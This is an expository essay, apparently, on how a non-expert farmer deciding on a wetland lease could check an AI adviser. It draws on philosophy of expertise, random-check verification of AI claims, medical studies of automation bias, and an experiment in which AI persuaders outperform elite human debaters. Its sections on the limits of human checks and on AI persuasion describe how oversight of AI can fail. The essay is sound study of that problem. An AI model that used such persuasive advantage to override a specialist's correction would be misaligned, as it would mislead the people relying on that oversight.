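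*Not So Expert Testimony*, an article from the legal trade body USLAW, offers a possible explanation. When two similarly qualified experts contradict each other, jurors conclude that the field has no consensus and trust the science less, so each expert may offset the other's influence.

Some other results are more favourable. In a mock sexual assault trial with 155 participants, an expert for the prosecution gave invalid testimony about hair samples. Participants acquitted more often when a defence expert explained its limits, but instructions from the judge made no difference. However, the prosecution's testimony was always invalid, so jurors who simply distrusted all experts would also have acquitted more often. In two studies of child abuse trials, jurors rated testimony based on research as more rigorous than testimony based on a syndrome with no scientific support. The jurors evidently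 had some ability to judge quality, but this doesn't show that a second expert improves it.

General scepticism would lead Ana to make more mistakes. Suppose that after hearing a second adviser disagree, she rejects 30% of the AI's recommendations, good and bad alike. Out of 100 questions, she catches 6 of the 20 wrong recommendations, up from 2, but she also rejects 24 of the 80 good ones. She therefore makes 14 + 24 = 38 mistakes, compared with 18 without the second adviser, assuming she would have accepted every good recommendation.

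### How much the gap shrinks

The argument in steps treats recognition as all or nothing, whereas in practice Ana will find a competent specialist some of the time. Her expected catch rate is then

catch rate = r × h + (1 − r) × w

where r is the chance that she picks a competent specialist, h is the share of the AI's errors that a competent one catches, and w is the share that an incompetent one catches. Take r as 70%, h as 60% and w as 10%, the same as Ana's own catch rate. (These figures are invented, and how often real specialists catch an AI's errors is a matter for experiment.) The catch rate is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%, so undetected errors come to 20% × 55% = 11% of questions.

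| How Ana chooses | Chance of a competent specialist | Catch rate | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| She decides by herself | none consulted | 10% | 18% |
| At random, from a pool that is half competent | 50% | 35% | 13% |
| By signs that are somewhat reliable | 70% | 45% | 11% |
| With perfect recognition | 100% | 60% | 8% |

The objection is right that some of the gap moves to the choice of specialist. If Ana could recognise competent hydrologists perfectly, she would have 8% undetected errors, and her imperfect judgment adds another 3 points. But the hand-off still removes 7 of the original 18 points, and most of that gain doesn't depend on recognising competence, since picking a hydrologist at random would remove 5. Step 3 is therefore too strong, because Ana can gain from asking a hydrologist without knowing that she is competent, as long as enough hydrologists are.

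In this example, each 10-point increase in r lowers the rate of undetected errors by one percentage point. If competent specialists caught only 20% of the AI's errors, even perfect recognition would only lower that rate to 16%, and Ana would gain little by choosing well.

The table assumes that incompetent specialists are no worse than Ana and that nobody raises false alarms. If incompetent specialists also rejected 30% of the AI's 80 good recommendations, hiring one would add an expected 24 mistakes per 100 questions. Ana hires one 30% of the time, so her average would rise by about 7, from 11 to just over 18, eliminating the benefit. The signs she relies on could also mislead her. If incompetent specialists were more confident than competent ones, choosing by confidence would be worse than choosing at random.

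### Track records and people who vouch

Goldman's main reply to the sceptic is that questions which time has settled give Ana a place to start. Suppose competent hydrologists are right about old cases 85% of the time and the others 60% of the time, and that the two kinds are equally common. If a hydrologist got all of five settled cases right, the chance that she is competent is

0.85⁵ / (0.85⁵ + 0.6⁵) = 0.444 / (0.444 + 0.078) = 85%

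If r is 85%, undetected errors fall to 9.5%. Ana can do this without knowing hydrology, as long as she has five honest records that weren't chosen for looking good. But a hydrologist, like a panel member, may be right on most questions and still miss most of the AI's mistakes.

Goldman adds that a few experts with proven records can support trust in many others. Students they train probably have similar knowledge, and the experts can also assess colleagues they never taught. Licensing boards and universities organize this training and assessment on a large scale, so Ana may never need to see a record herself.

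According to step 6, this only pushes the difficulty back, but a further link can help even if Ana chooses it imperfectly. Suppose that someone who knows the field picks a competent specialist 90% of the time, while someone who doesn't know it does so only 50% of the time, no better than chance. If Ana has a 70% chance of choosing a knowledgeable recommender, her chance of getting a competent specialist is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 78%, up from 70% when she chose directly. Adding more links with the same odds raises the figure towards 83%, but no higher. On these numbers, the regress doesn't cancel the gain, but undetected errors level off at just under 10% and never fall to 8%.

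This calculation assumes that the people at each link make unrelated mistakes, which won't be true if they all learned from the same outdated flood model.

American courts have had trouble with this kind of vouching. From 1923 until *Daubert* in 1993, the test for admitting scientific testimony was whether its basis was generally accepted in its field. Since then, judges have also considered factors such as peer review. Both approaches depend on the opinions of other experts, but a judge still has to apply them. Beecher-Monas, a law professor, argues that many judges ignore the science and use rules of convenience instead, and so exclude uncontroversial evidence and admit evidence with no scientific basis.

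Levy accepts that people use Goldman's signs and can gain knowledge from them, but he thinks the signs only extend trust that a person already has. If Ana rightly trusts an agricultural college, she can trust the hydrologist it recommends. But if she trusts a website that sells drainage equipment, the same reasoning will lead her to trust its hydrologist, and the two cases will look alike to her. Levy thinks the signs help least when people don't know whom to trust or already trust the wrong source. He recommends improving the conditions for trust instead of giving novices better tests.

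### Checking the answer instead of the adviser

Ana wouldn't need to judge anyone's competence if she could check the answer itself, and some answers are much easier to check than to find. Levy concedes in a footnote that settling a dispute between experts may take less expertise than answering the question from scratch, partly because the person judging can build on what the experts agree about.

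Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when a person can rely on such checks without being able to see how an AI reached its answer. Their example is an AI that proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. An organiser who couldn't have produced the schedule can still pick a requirement at random, such as one speaker's two sessions not overlapping, and check the times against the original records.

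Their guarantee against accepting a false claim holds however cleverly the AI answers, but it requires that:

- the claim is definitely true or false, and nobody changes it during the review
- each check that counts as evidence has a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the AI says
- the person carries out each check correctly with at least a known probability, even if the AI presents its answers in a confusing way.

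The person rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it only after enough passes. If a correctly performed check lets a false claim through with probability at most q, and the person performs it correctly with probability at least c, the chance that a false claim passes is at most

1 − c × (1 − q)

These limits multiply across checks. Suppose each check would expose at least half of all false claims, and Ana performs it correctly 90% of the time. A false claim then has at most a 55% chance of passing each check (1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55), and she needs six passes to bring her risk of accepting one below 5% (0.55⁶ = 0.028). But a slip can also make her reject a true claim. Even if the AI always supplies what she asks for, a true claim is guaranteed only a 53% chance of surviving all six checks (0.9⁶). If she performed each check correctly 99% of the time, she would need only five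 passes, and a true claim would survive at least 95% of the time.

Several small checks can be safer than one large one because people make fewer slips on them. Zhang and colleagues compare recalculating the product of two large tables of numbers with running five quick random tests of it, using the same total effort. Under their assumed human error rates, the chance of accepting a wrong product is at most 6.2% for the recalculation and 3.3% for the five tests. The advantage depends on those assumptions. When they assume the recalculation is half as demanding, its upper limit falls to 3.4%, which also meets the 5% target.

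Rare errors are much harder to rule out. If a schedule has 100 requirements and perhaps only one conflict, a random check has a 1% chance of finding it. Someone who gets each check right 90% of the time would need more than 300 checks to get the risk of missing it below 5%. Asking follow-up questions about suspicious entries may be quicker, but the AI's answers can steer those questions. Zhang and colleagues therefore have the person make a fixed share of the checks at random, which the AI cannot influence.

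They haven't tested the method on people. Their simulations used one AI model to question another, without the method's random checks. On a set of difficult science questions, a small model accepted 7 of a larger model's 47 wrong initial answers without any revision, and 101 of its 151 right ones. On a harder exam, the small model accepted 32% of the wrong answers and only 25% of the right ones, so its approval no longer indicated that an answer was more likely to be right. A stronger pair of models accepted 37% of wrong answers and 73% of right ones on the harder exam. Questioning an adviser evidently isn't enough if the questioner can't follow the subject.

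If the AI claims that the 100 well readings in its forecast match Ana's logbook, she can check a random sample of them, and she can check a hydrologist's report the same way. This would expose widespread copying errors fairly quickly, but it wouldn't show that the readings were accurate or that the flood model's conclusion from them was right. Nobody can give her a quick test with a known chance of exposing a bad 15-year forecast, so she still has to rely on someone's record or reputation for that part.

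Zhang and colleagues also exclude questions about preferences, so Ana can't use their method to find out whether she would rather keep the land or go on farming it.

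## Can anyone else settle what a person values? The opposing arguments

Ana's decision depends on the chance that her wet fields will fail and on v, the value of the lease to her. Specialists, panels and debating AIs can all help estimate the chance of failure, but so far nobody has been able to tell her v. Some philosophers think only Ana can settle v, because she partly determines it. Others think she can be wrong about v and that someone else may sometimes know it better. One compromise is for outsiders to establish the facts and for Ana to decide how to weigh them.

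### Authority over one's own mind

People normally take a person's word for what she wants. In *Expressing First-Person Authority*, Parrott compares this with trusting a mechanic about a car and finds two differences.

A mechanic becomes more believable as he cites more evidence. But if Ana says she wants to go on farming, and her evidence is that her therapist thinks so and that she has noticed herself lingering near the tractor, most people would be less inclined to take her word for it. A second difference is that two equally skilled mechanics deserve equal trust, but a sister who knew Ana's mind as well as Ana does still wouldn't be owed the same deference about it.

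Parrott's explanation is that Ana can determine what she wants, not just observe it, by judging what is worth wanting, and that nobody else can do this for her. He doesn't treat the two differences as proof, since they might also arise because people know their own minds better than others do.

Moran (2004), in *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, similarly distinguishes theoretical questions from deliberative ones. A person answers a theoretical question about herself, such as "What do I feel about him?", by discovering a state of mind she is already in. She answers a deliberative question, such as "What am I going to do now?", by making a decision. An AI that had read all Ana's letters might predict with 90% confidence that she would keep farming. Ana could believe the prediction and still have to decide. Letting the forecast decide for her would be what Moran, following Jean-Paul Sartre,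 calls bad faith, which can involve replacing one kind of question with the other to avoid the demands of the original question.

Psychologists have found that people often form preferences only when they have to choose. In experiments published in 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people a likely small prize or an unlikely large one. Many chose the likely prize but put a higher price on the unlikely one, so their preference depended on how the researchers asked. If Ana has never had to choose between the land and the farming, there may be no v to discover yet. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) reports a similar criticism of attempts to predict patients' wishes. If v doesn't exist until Ana chooses, she is its only possible source, but not a very steady one, since a different question might have produced a different answer.

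### Choices that change the person who makes them

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach a person something she couldn't have learned any other way and change what she cares about. Her best-known example is having a first child. A woman can't know beforehand what being a parent will be like for her, and she may judge her life by different values afterwards.

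Giving up the wet fields could change Ana in this way. Suppose that if she signs the lease, she will grow to love the marsh and score the lease at 9, but if she keeps farming, she will become more attached to the work and score the lease at 2. She will score farming at 4 either way. Whichever she chooses, she will later think she chose well, so even a perfect forecast of her future attitudes wouldn't tell her what to do.

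Wilkinson and colleagues discuss Hannah Jones, a British girl with heart failure who refused a transplant, later changed her mind and had the operation, and at 18 said she was glad. If she had kept refusing, she would probably have died, and there would have been no older Hannah to regret it. Wilkinson and colleagues think that if a young person will very likely regret a choice, that is one reason to oppose it, though they note that others defend a "right to be wrong".

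Paul suggests that people facing such choices can ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like. Ana would also have to answer that question herself.

### Taking moral views on trust

Some questions about values are also moral questions. Suppose Ana once half-promised her brother work on the wet fields, and she isn't sure whether signing the lease would wrong him. She could ask a wise friend and simply believe the answer.

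Alison Hills argued against adopting another person's bare moral verdict in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), although she allowed for exceptions. On her view, a person may trust a friend on the facts and may take moral advice if they assess it critically. She restates this view in *Moral Testimony* (2013), a survey of the debate.

Hills's reason is that moral understanding consists of abilities, such as explaining why an act is wrong and working out what to do in a similar case. People usually develop these abilities through practice, and a verdict alone doesn't pass them on. If the friend says only that signing would be wrong, Ana can't tell whether it would still be wrong if the lease lasted five years, or if her brother had found another job. Hills adds that even if Ana's action were right, it would lack moral worth, because she wouldn't be acting for the reasons that make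 it right. But Hills accepts that people with poor moral judgment may do better to follow someone else's.

Sarah McGrath examined the same unease in *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009), and later discussed it with the bioethicists Pierson and Gibert in the *Sarah McGrath* episode of their podcast. People don't find it strange if a man turns left because his wife has a better sense of direction, but they do if he thinks eating meat is fine and becomes a vegetarian anyway, when his only reason is that his wife says it is wrong.

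McGrath's main worry about deferring to moral experts is that they are hard to identify. She doesn't think deferring to them is wrong in principle. Anyone can check a weather app by looking outside, but people have to use their own moral judgment to check a moral philosopher. If their judgment is poor, they will probably choose a poor adviser. Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence about an expert, but they are much harder to find on moral questions.

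Another explanation, from *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, is that deferring on moral questions looks suspicious for the same reason as deferring to someone no better placed to judge than oneself.

These arguments are about right and wrong, while Ana's main question is what she wants. McGrath's remarks about taste are closer to that question. Nobody starts liking a food because someone else says it is good. If the value of the lease is like a taste, taking it on trust makes even less sense than taking a moral view on trust. But if there is a fact about what would be good for Ana, somebody else might know it.

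### What other people can see

People can be wrong about themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) describes a study from a 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. Participants said they had chosen a product for its quality, although the products were identical and participants seemed to have chosen by position. Wilson later accepted that such findings concern the unconscious causes of decisions and don't show how well people know their current states of mind. So Ana may be right that she wants to keep the land but wrong about why.

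Simine Vazire (2010) compared people's ratings of their own traits with ratings by friends and strangers, and checked them against behaviour and test results. People judged their own anxiety and self-esteem better than others did, while friends were better at judging intelligence and creativity. Neither was clearly better at judging outgoing traits such as talkativeness. She argues that others can't easily see inner states, while people find it hard to judge themselves on traits that are flattering to have.

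Vazire studied traits, so her results don't show that a friend could supply v. But a friend may remember how miserable Ana was after she sold her sheep, which is useful evidence about how she would feel about the lease.

Parrott can accept all this. On his account, Ana's authority doesn't depend on her being the best observer of her own mind, so her sister could be better at predicting what Ana will want and still have no authority to decide it.

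Believing what others say about oneself also has risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an imaginary patient, Kate, who believes her therapist's claim that she distrusts her mother, when in fact she trusts her mother. An AI could mislead Ana about her own wishes in the same way.

### Ideal advisers

Ideal-adviser theories explain how someone else could be right about what is good for Ana when she is wrong. In Peter Railton's 1986 version, what is good for a person is what she would want her actual self to want if she were fully informed and thinking clearly. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids, and so would anyone else who understood his condition.

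In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith gave a similar account of what a person has reason to do. A man who loses a squash match may be so angry that he wants to hit his opponent. If he were fully rational, he would shake his opponent's hand. But his fully rational self would advise the angry man to leave the court, because he might lose control if he went any closer. Likewise, a fully informed Ana might know how to farm through the floods and still advise the actual Ana to sign.

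On a theory like this, v has a correct value, and Ana could get it wrong. She might put it at 6 when her fully informed self would put it at 2.

David Sobel objected in 1994 that one person might not be able to hold all the information needed. Some lives feel the way they do partly because the person living them doesn't know the alternatives. To know what it is like to farm without ever having imagined another life, the fully informed Ana would have to forget the lives she is meant to compare it with.

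Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that so much information could change a person's character. The fully informed Ana might care about such different things that the actual Ana would have no reason to accept her advice. The order in which Ana learned things could also matter. If she would prefer one option after imagining the marsh first and another after imagining the harvests first, there would be no single ideal adviser to consult.

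Even if the objections fail, these theories define the right answer without giving a way to find it. The milk example is convincing because nobody doubts that Lonnie wants to feel better. His mistake is about the facts, so the example doesn't show that an adviser could tell him what to aim for. An AI that claimed to speak for a fully informed Ana would have to judge what she should aim for, and she couldn't check that judgment.

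### When deferring may be a duty

David Enoch defends moral deference more directly in *A Defense Of Moral Deference* (2014). *Moral Deference*, a summary of his argument, starts from the claim that people must minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal. Suppose Ana is right about 60% of questions like the one about her brother, and she knows a friend who is right about 90%. Deferring would cut her risk of wronging him from 40% to 10%. On Enoch's view, refusing to defer would then be a moral failing.

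Enoch explains the unease through the emotions that go with moral judgments. Ana should feel for her brother and his lost work, but someone who only follows a verdict may care about avoiding "whatever is wrong" without seeing what is bad about it. He thinks the unease extends beyond morality to other questions about what a person should do.

Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, takes a position between Hills and Enoch. He thinks people should sometimes adopt a moral view on trust when a decision is urgent, but that never thinking it through afterwards is usually a failing. Nobody minds if a person has relied on someone's word for 20 years about how far arctic foxes range, but it is more disappointing if someone's word is still her only reason for believing that hunting them to extinction is wrong.

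If the lease offer expired on Friday, Ana could follow her friend's advice now and think about her duties to her brother later. Thinking about them later might improve how she treats him, but it wouldn't release her from the lease.

Enoch's argument is weaker when the question is whether Ana cares more about the land or the farming. If she gets that wrong, she mostly harms herself, so a duty to avoid wronging others gives her little reason to let someone else decide.

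### Dividing the question

The compromise is to let outsiders settle the facts and consequences while Ana weighs them. McGrath's distinction between pure and impure deference supports this. In impure deference, a person accepts the moral verdict of someone else who knows more of the facts, as when a student accepts a historian's view of which Nazi was the worst. Hills says nobody disputes that people may rely on others for such facts.

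The UK Supreme Court applied a similar division to medicine in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). A woman with diabetes had faced a 9% to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her doctor hadn't told her, partly because the doctor thought women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean. The court ruled that the doctor should have told her. Doctors could assess the size of the risk, but the patient was entitled to decide whether to take it.

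The division can make the value question easier for Ana. She only needs to know whether v is higher than the value of continuing to farm, which is 4 if the hydrologist puts the chance of failure at 60%. At 90%, that value falls to 1, so she should sign if she sees even modest value in keeping the land.

But v depends on facts. Suppose the lease would be worth 8 to Ana if her grandchildren could farm the fields again afterwards, and 3 if the soil would have changed too much. A soil scientist who thinks the two outcomes are equally likely can help her reach an average of 5.5. If ten such yes-or-no facts matter, there are 1,024 combinations, too many for her to score. Somebody has to choose which facts she considers, and that person needs some idea of what she cares about.

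Moran's account makes this problem harder to avoid. He says that people make up their minds by considering the reasons for and against, not by examining themselves. If Ana decides about the lease this way, she will think about the soil, the marsh and her family. She has the authority to weigh them, but she will weigh them badly if she can't take in what the soil scientist tells her.

Some relevant facts may be impossible to convey in a report. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* criticises Hills for overlooking how much first-hand experience contributes to moral understanding. Ana could read that the fields will be flooded from November to March without grasping what it would be like to look out at them every winter.

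Outsiders' facts can also contain value judgments. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the crop will fail at least one year in three and a 35% chance that it will fail at least two years in three. Which figure Ana should use depends on how many failed harvests she would put up with before selling. If she would sell at one year in three, farming is worth only 4, so with v at 6 she should sign. If she would hold out until two years in three, farming is worth 6.5 and she should continue. A hydrologist who reports only the chance that the fields will become "unfarmable" has chosen that threshold for her.

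### How law and medicine decide for people who cannot

Doctors and courts already have rules for choosing on behalf of someone who lacks capacity. In English law, a person lacks capacity if she can't understand, remember or weigh the relevant information, or can't communicate a decision.

| Standard | Who decides | What guides the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Advance directive | The person, beforehand | Instructions she wrote while she had capacity |
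| Substituted judgment | A proxy, often a relative | What she would have chosen |
| Best interests | A proxy, doctor or court | What would be best for her overall |
| Supported decision-making | The person herself | Her own wishes, with help to understand the options and express a choice |

Advance directives often don't cover what actually happens. Ana's instruction to "protect the farm" has the same weakness, since she gave it before anyone had mentioned a wetland lease.

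In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state who had left no directive. Her husband and parents disagreed about whether she would have wanted doctors to keep feeding her through a tube. Under substituted judgment, her family should try to work out what she would have chosen, even if they would choose differently. Relatives often get this wrong, so Earp and colleagues propose training an AI on a patient's own writings and past decisions to predict what that patient would choose.

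Some critics of an earlier predictor that relied on surveys of similar people argued that respecting a patient's autonomy takes more than a correct prediction, because the decision should also rest on her own reasons. Patients may also care how the decision is made. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, ask which matters more, the treatment a patient gets or who chooses it. Ana might rather make her own mistake than have an AI guess correctly for her, or she might be relieved to let her sister decide.

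The best-interests standard gives the proxy more freedom. A doctor could approve treatment for an unconscious patient whose values she doesn't know, though English law requires decision-makers to consider any of the patient's wishes they can discover. Supported decision-making instead keeps the choice with the person. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) requires states to give disabled people access to such support.

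Ana has capacity because she can understand the main features of the lease, weigh them and say what she wants. Her AI knows far more about wet soil, but patients nearly always know less than their surgeons, and this doesn't entitle the surgeons to choose for them. Wilkinson and colleagues note that doctors generally respect the decisions of adults with capacity, even unwise ones.

Applying substituted judgment to Ana would therefore stretch it. A proxy normally asks what an unconscious patient would choose if she could decide, but Ana can decide. The AI would have to ask what she would choose if she knew as much as it does. That is much closer to Railton's question, so Sobel's and Rosati's objections would apply. Supported decision-making suits her better, because it is meant to help a person make her own choice.

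An AI could give that kind of support by simulating how Ana's values might change. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a proposed "digital life model" that would do this for competent adults who want to think about their future. It would combine a model of the person with evidence about how similar people reacted to similar choices. Researchers would still need a way to test its accuracy, and its forecasts could only inform her decision.

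### What this means for Ana's advisers

| Position | Specialist | Panel | AI advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Ana can settle v | Reports the facts and has no special standing on what the lease is worth to her | Members describe their own experience but don't vote on her choice | Ask questions and offer reasons, without treating a prediction as her answer |
| Others sometimes can | Must know Ana or human well-being, since knowing about water isn't enough | Friends and people who have signed similar leases judge what she would want if better informed | An AI trained on her writings could act as a proxy if someone can test its predictions |
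| Divide the question | Estimates the chance of failure and explains what each choice would lead to | Pools evidence and points out consequences she may have missed | Debate the facts, then show her how high v must be for the lease to be worth signing |

The three positions lead to different advice if Ana says she doesn't know what she wants. If only she can settle it, her AI could look for more time or a shorter trial lease, so she can decide without committing for 40 years. If others sometimes know better, the AI could ask her sister for a provisional answer. If the question can be divided, the AI could first check whether her uncertainty affects the choice. If she is sure only that v is between 5 and 8, she should sign at a 60% chance of failure, because even 5 is more than the 4 that farming is worth. At a 30% chance, farming is worth 7, so she would have to narrow the range before choosing.

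## Do specialists catch the errors of an AI that knows more than they do?

Whether Ana should hire a hydrologist depends largely on the hydrologist's catch rate, which the earlier examples assumed to be 60%. Researchers have measured something close to a catch rate in medicine, where doctors already work with AI systems that outscore them on some questions and somebody usually knows the right diagnosis.

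### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in summer 2025. Forty-four physicians, all with 20 hours of training in how to use AI critically, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half got recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

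That average includes three cases in which both groups got good advice. If all the damage came from the other three, the physicians lost about 28 points on those. NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors, reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss may have been larger among physicians who read the wrong advice.

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than an AI's own. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) used an AI's own errors in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They asked 259 clinicians in nine US states to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. Each clinician treated three patients without AI, then six with it. On decisions that the AI mostly got wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time alone and 50% of the time after seeing its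 predictions.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how often specialists catch an AI's errors. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions and could change their answers after seeing the AI's answers and cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the AI's help.

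It is less clear that the doctors helped the AI. The published counts imply that the AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the doctors ended with the right answer in 31 of those (34%). In the 644 decisions where the AI was right, the doctors ended with a wrong answer in 67, mostly because they stuck to their own mistake. Overall, the doctors were right 608 times, 36 fewer than if they had accepted every answer from the AI.

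Teams of physicians and AI often seem to do no better than the AI alone. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, quotes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that found this. But *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which cardiologists who oversaw AMIE, a medical AI from Google, caught most of its hallucinations, and the combination made fewer errors overall. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of AMIE's responses, though they often called them mild. One was a feature of the heart that the scan report didn't mention. A cardiologist can catch that by rereading the report, even if the AI knows more cardiology than she does.

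### Whether seniority protects them

Experience helps specialists catch an AI's errors, but only partly. In a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, 27 radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Jabbour and colleagues found a smaller gap of the same kind. Wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 10 points among physicians and by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who train for less time. The researchers treat that comparison as exploratory.

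Resisting an AI's advice helps only when the advice is wrong. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, when the AI contradicted their first diagnosis, professors accepted its advice 66% of the time, compared with 84% for senior residents. When the professors rejected the advice, their final diagnosis was right in only 11 of 26 cases. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found mixed results across ten studies of whether expertise changes what clinicians do with AI advice.

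### Research questions the experts had already worked on

Specialists do much better where they still know more than the AI. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate computing power for experiments. Members of the original research teams then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

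The reviewers confidently rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. A busy reader might miss this sort of mistake because the experiments ran properly and the agent reported them honestly.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approach to the question. Two papers are also a small sample. The AI's own reviewing tool was more lenient, mostly returning a "Weak Reject", but it never accepted a draft either. Kirgis and colleagues can't say whether that tool can distinguish good papers from bad ones or rejects everything.

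The reviewers had spent months working on the same question, which most specialists haven't. Kirgis and colleagues contrast this with ordinary peer review. When two committees at the NeurIPS conference reviewed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A hydrologist who had spent months on Ana's fields would be in a similar position to the original researchers, but one who visits for an afternoon is more like a conference reviewer.

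### Too many proofs to check

Mathematics is now a test of how much of an AI's work specialists can check. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and the independent mathematicians the company consulted about the release have not endorsed the findings.

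A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. It isn't clear who found the errors. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* says researchers did, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's account that its own audit found them. The 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the 722 papers. The share with problems may be higher, because a company representative said that about half of the results were published without full verification.

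OpenAI had translated about 300 of the results into a form that a computer can check, but Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that human validation of the whole release could take years. If a mathematician in the right field needed two weeks per manuscript, all 722 would take about 28 years of one person's time, and few people are in the right field for any given paper. Even those people may struggle to understand it. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

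Mathematicians can leave much of this work to the program Lean, which verifies each logical step. They still have to judge whether the formal statement matches the claim in the paper and whether its assumptions are reasonable. There is no equivalent of Lean for Ana's drainage forecast, so a hydrologist would have to do all the checking.

### When the specialist and the AI disagree in front of Ana

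A hydrologist who catches an error still has to convince Ana, unless Ana has agreed in advance to follow her advice. The AI may well be more convincing than the hydrologist. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 listeners. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after exchanging messages for about 14 minutes with either an AI or a human persuader.

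The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win cash bonuses. The AI systems still moved listeners 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale. The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching did not significantly change how persuasive they were.

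The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Listeners were also poor at noticing false claims. Their sense of whether a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

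Suppose the hydrologist catches 60% of the AI's errors, but Ana sides with her in only half of those disputes. Only 30% of the errors are then corrected, so Ana accepts wrong answers on 14% of questions (0.20 × 0.70) instead of 8%. In a follow-up survey of listeners five to ten months later, most of the AI's persuasive effect had worn off, but Ana would have signed the lease by then.

The experiments differ from Ana's situation in several ways. They tested expert debaters rather than specialists in the subject. The proposals had no known right answer, so the results don't show whether listeners follow the AI when it is wrong about a fact. Each listener heard from only one persuader, whereas Ana would hear from both. The persuaders and listeners were also strangers who communicated by typing. A hydrologist who has advised the family for years and can walk Ana down to the ditch might do a lot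 better.

Ana could ask both for written statements of the same length and take a few days to read them. That would remove the AI's advantage in speed and volume but wouldn't tell her who was right. She could also decide beforehand always to believe the hydrologist, but if the hydrologist resembles the ear professors, she will be wrong in many of the cases where she insists.

### Why specialists miss errors, and what could help

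A specialist may miss an AI's error because she lacks the knowledge to see it, because she has the knowledge but trusts the AI over her own judgment, or because she doesn't have time to look. These causes call for different remedies. The dermatology study distinguishes the first two, because the doctors answered each question before they saw the AI's advice. Of the 61 decisions in which the doctors did not correct an AI error, their first answer had already been wrong in 44. In the other 17, they had been right and changed their minds.

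Jabbour and colleagues' results show a similar split. Clinicians were wrong 38% of the time without AI and 50% of the time with its bad predictions. So in both studies, roughly three-quarters of the failures would probably have happened without the AI's influence. Misplaced trust accounts for the rest. Its share could be much larger where an AI has first built up a good record, as the simulated AI did with the radiologists.

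Training in the subject can supply missing knowledge, but only up to the limit of what people in the field know. It would not help anyone catch an error in a proof that no mathematician can follow. Training in the weaknesses of AI is meant to correct misplaced trust, but there is little evidence that it works. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of this training and still lost 14 points, although the trial had no untrained group to compare them with.

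Trust also depends on how the AI presents its answer. When dermatologists were initially right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the AI's citations seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. Even clear evidence of an error may not stop specialists from following an AI. In two experiments reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians followed an AI's classification of patients despite having information that showed it was wrong.

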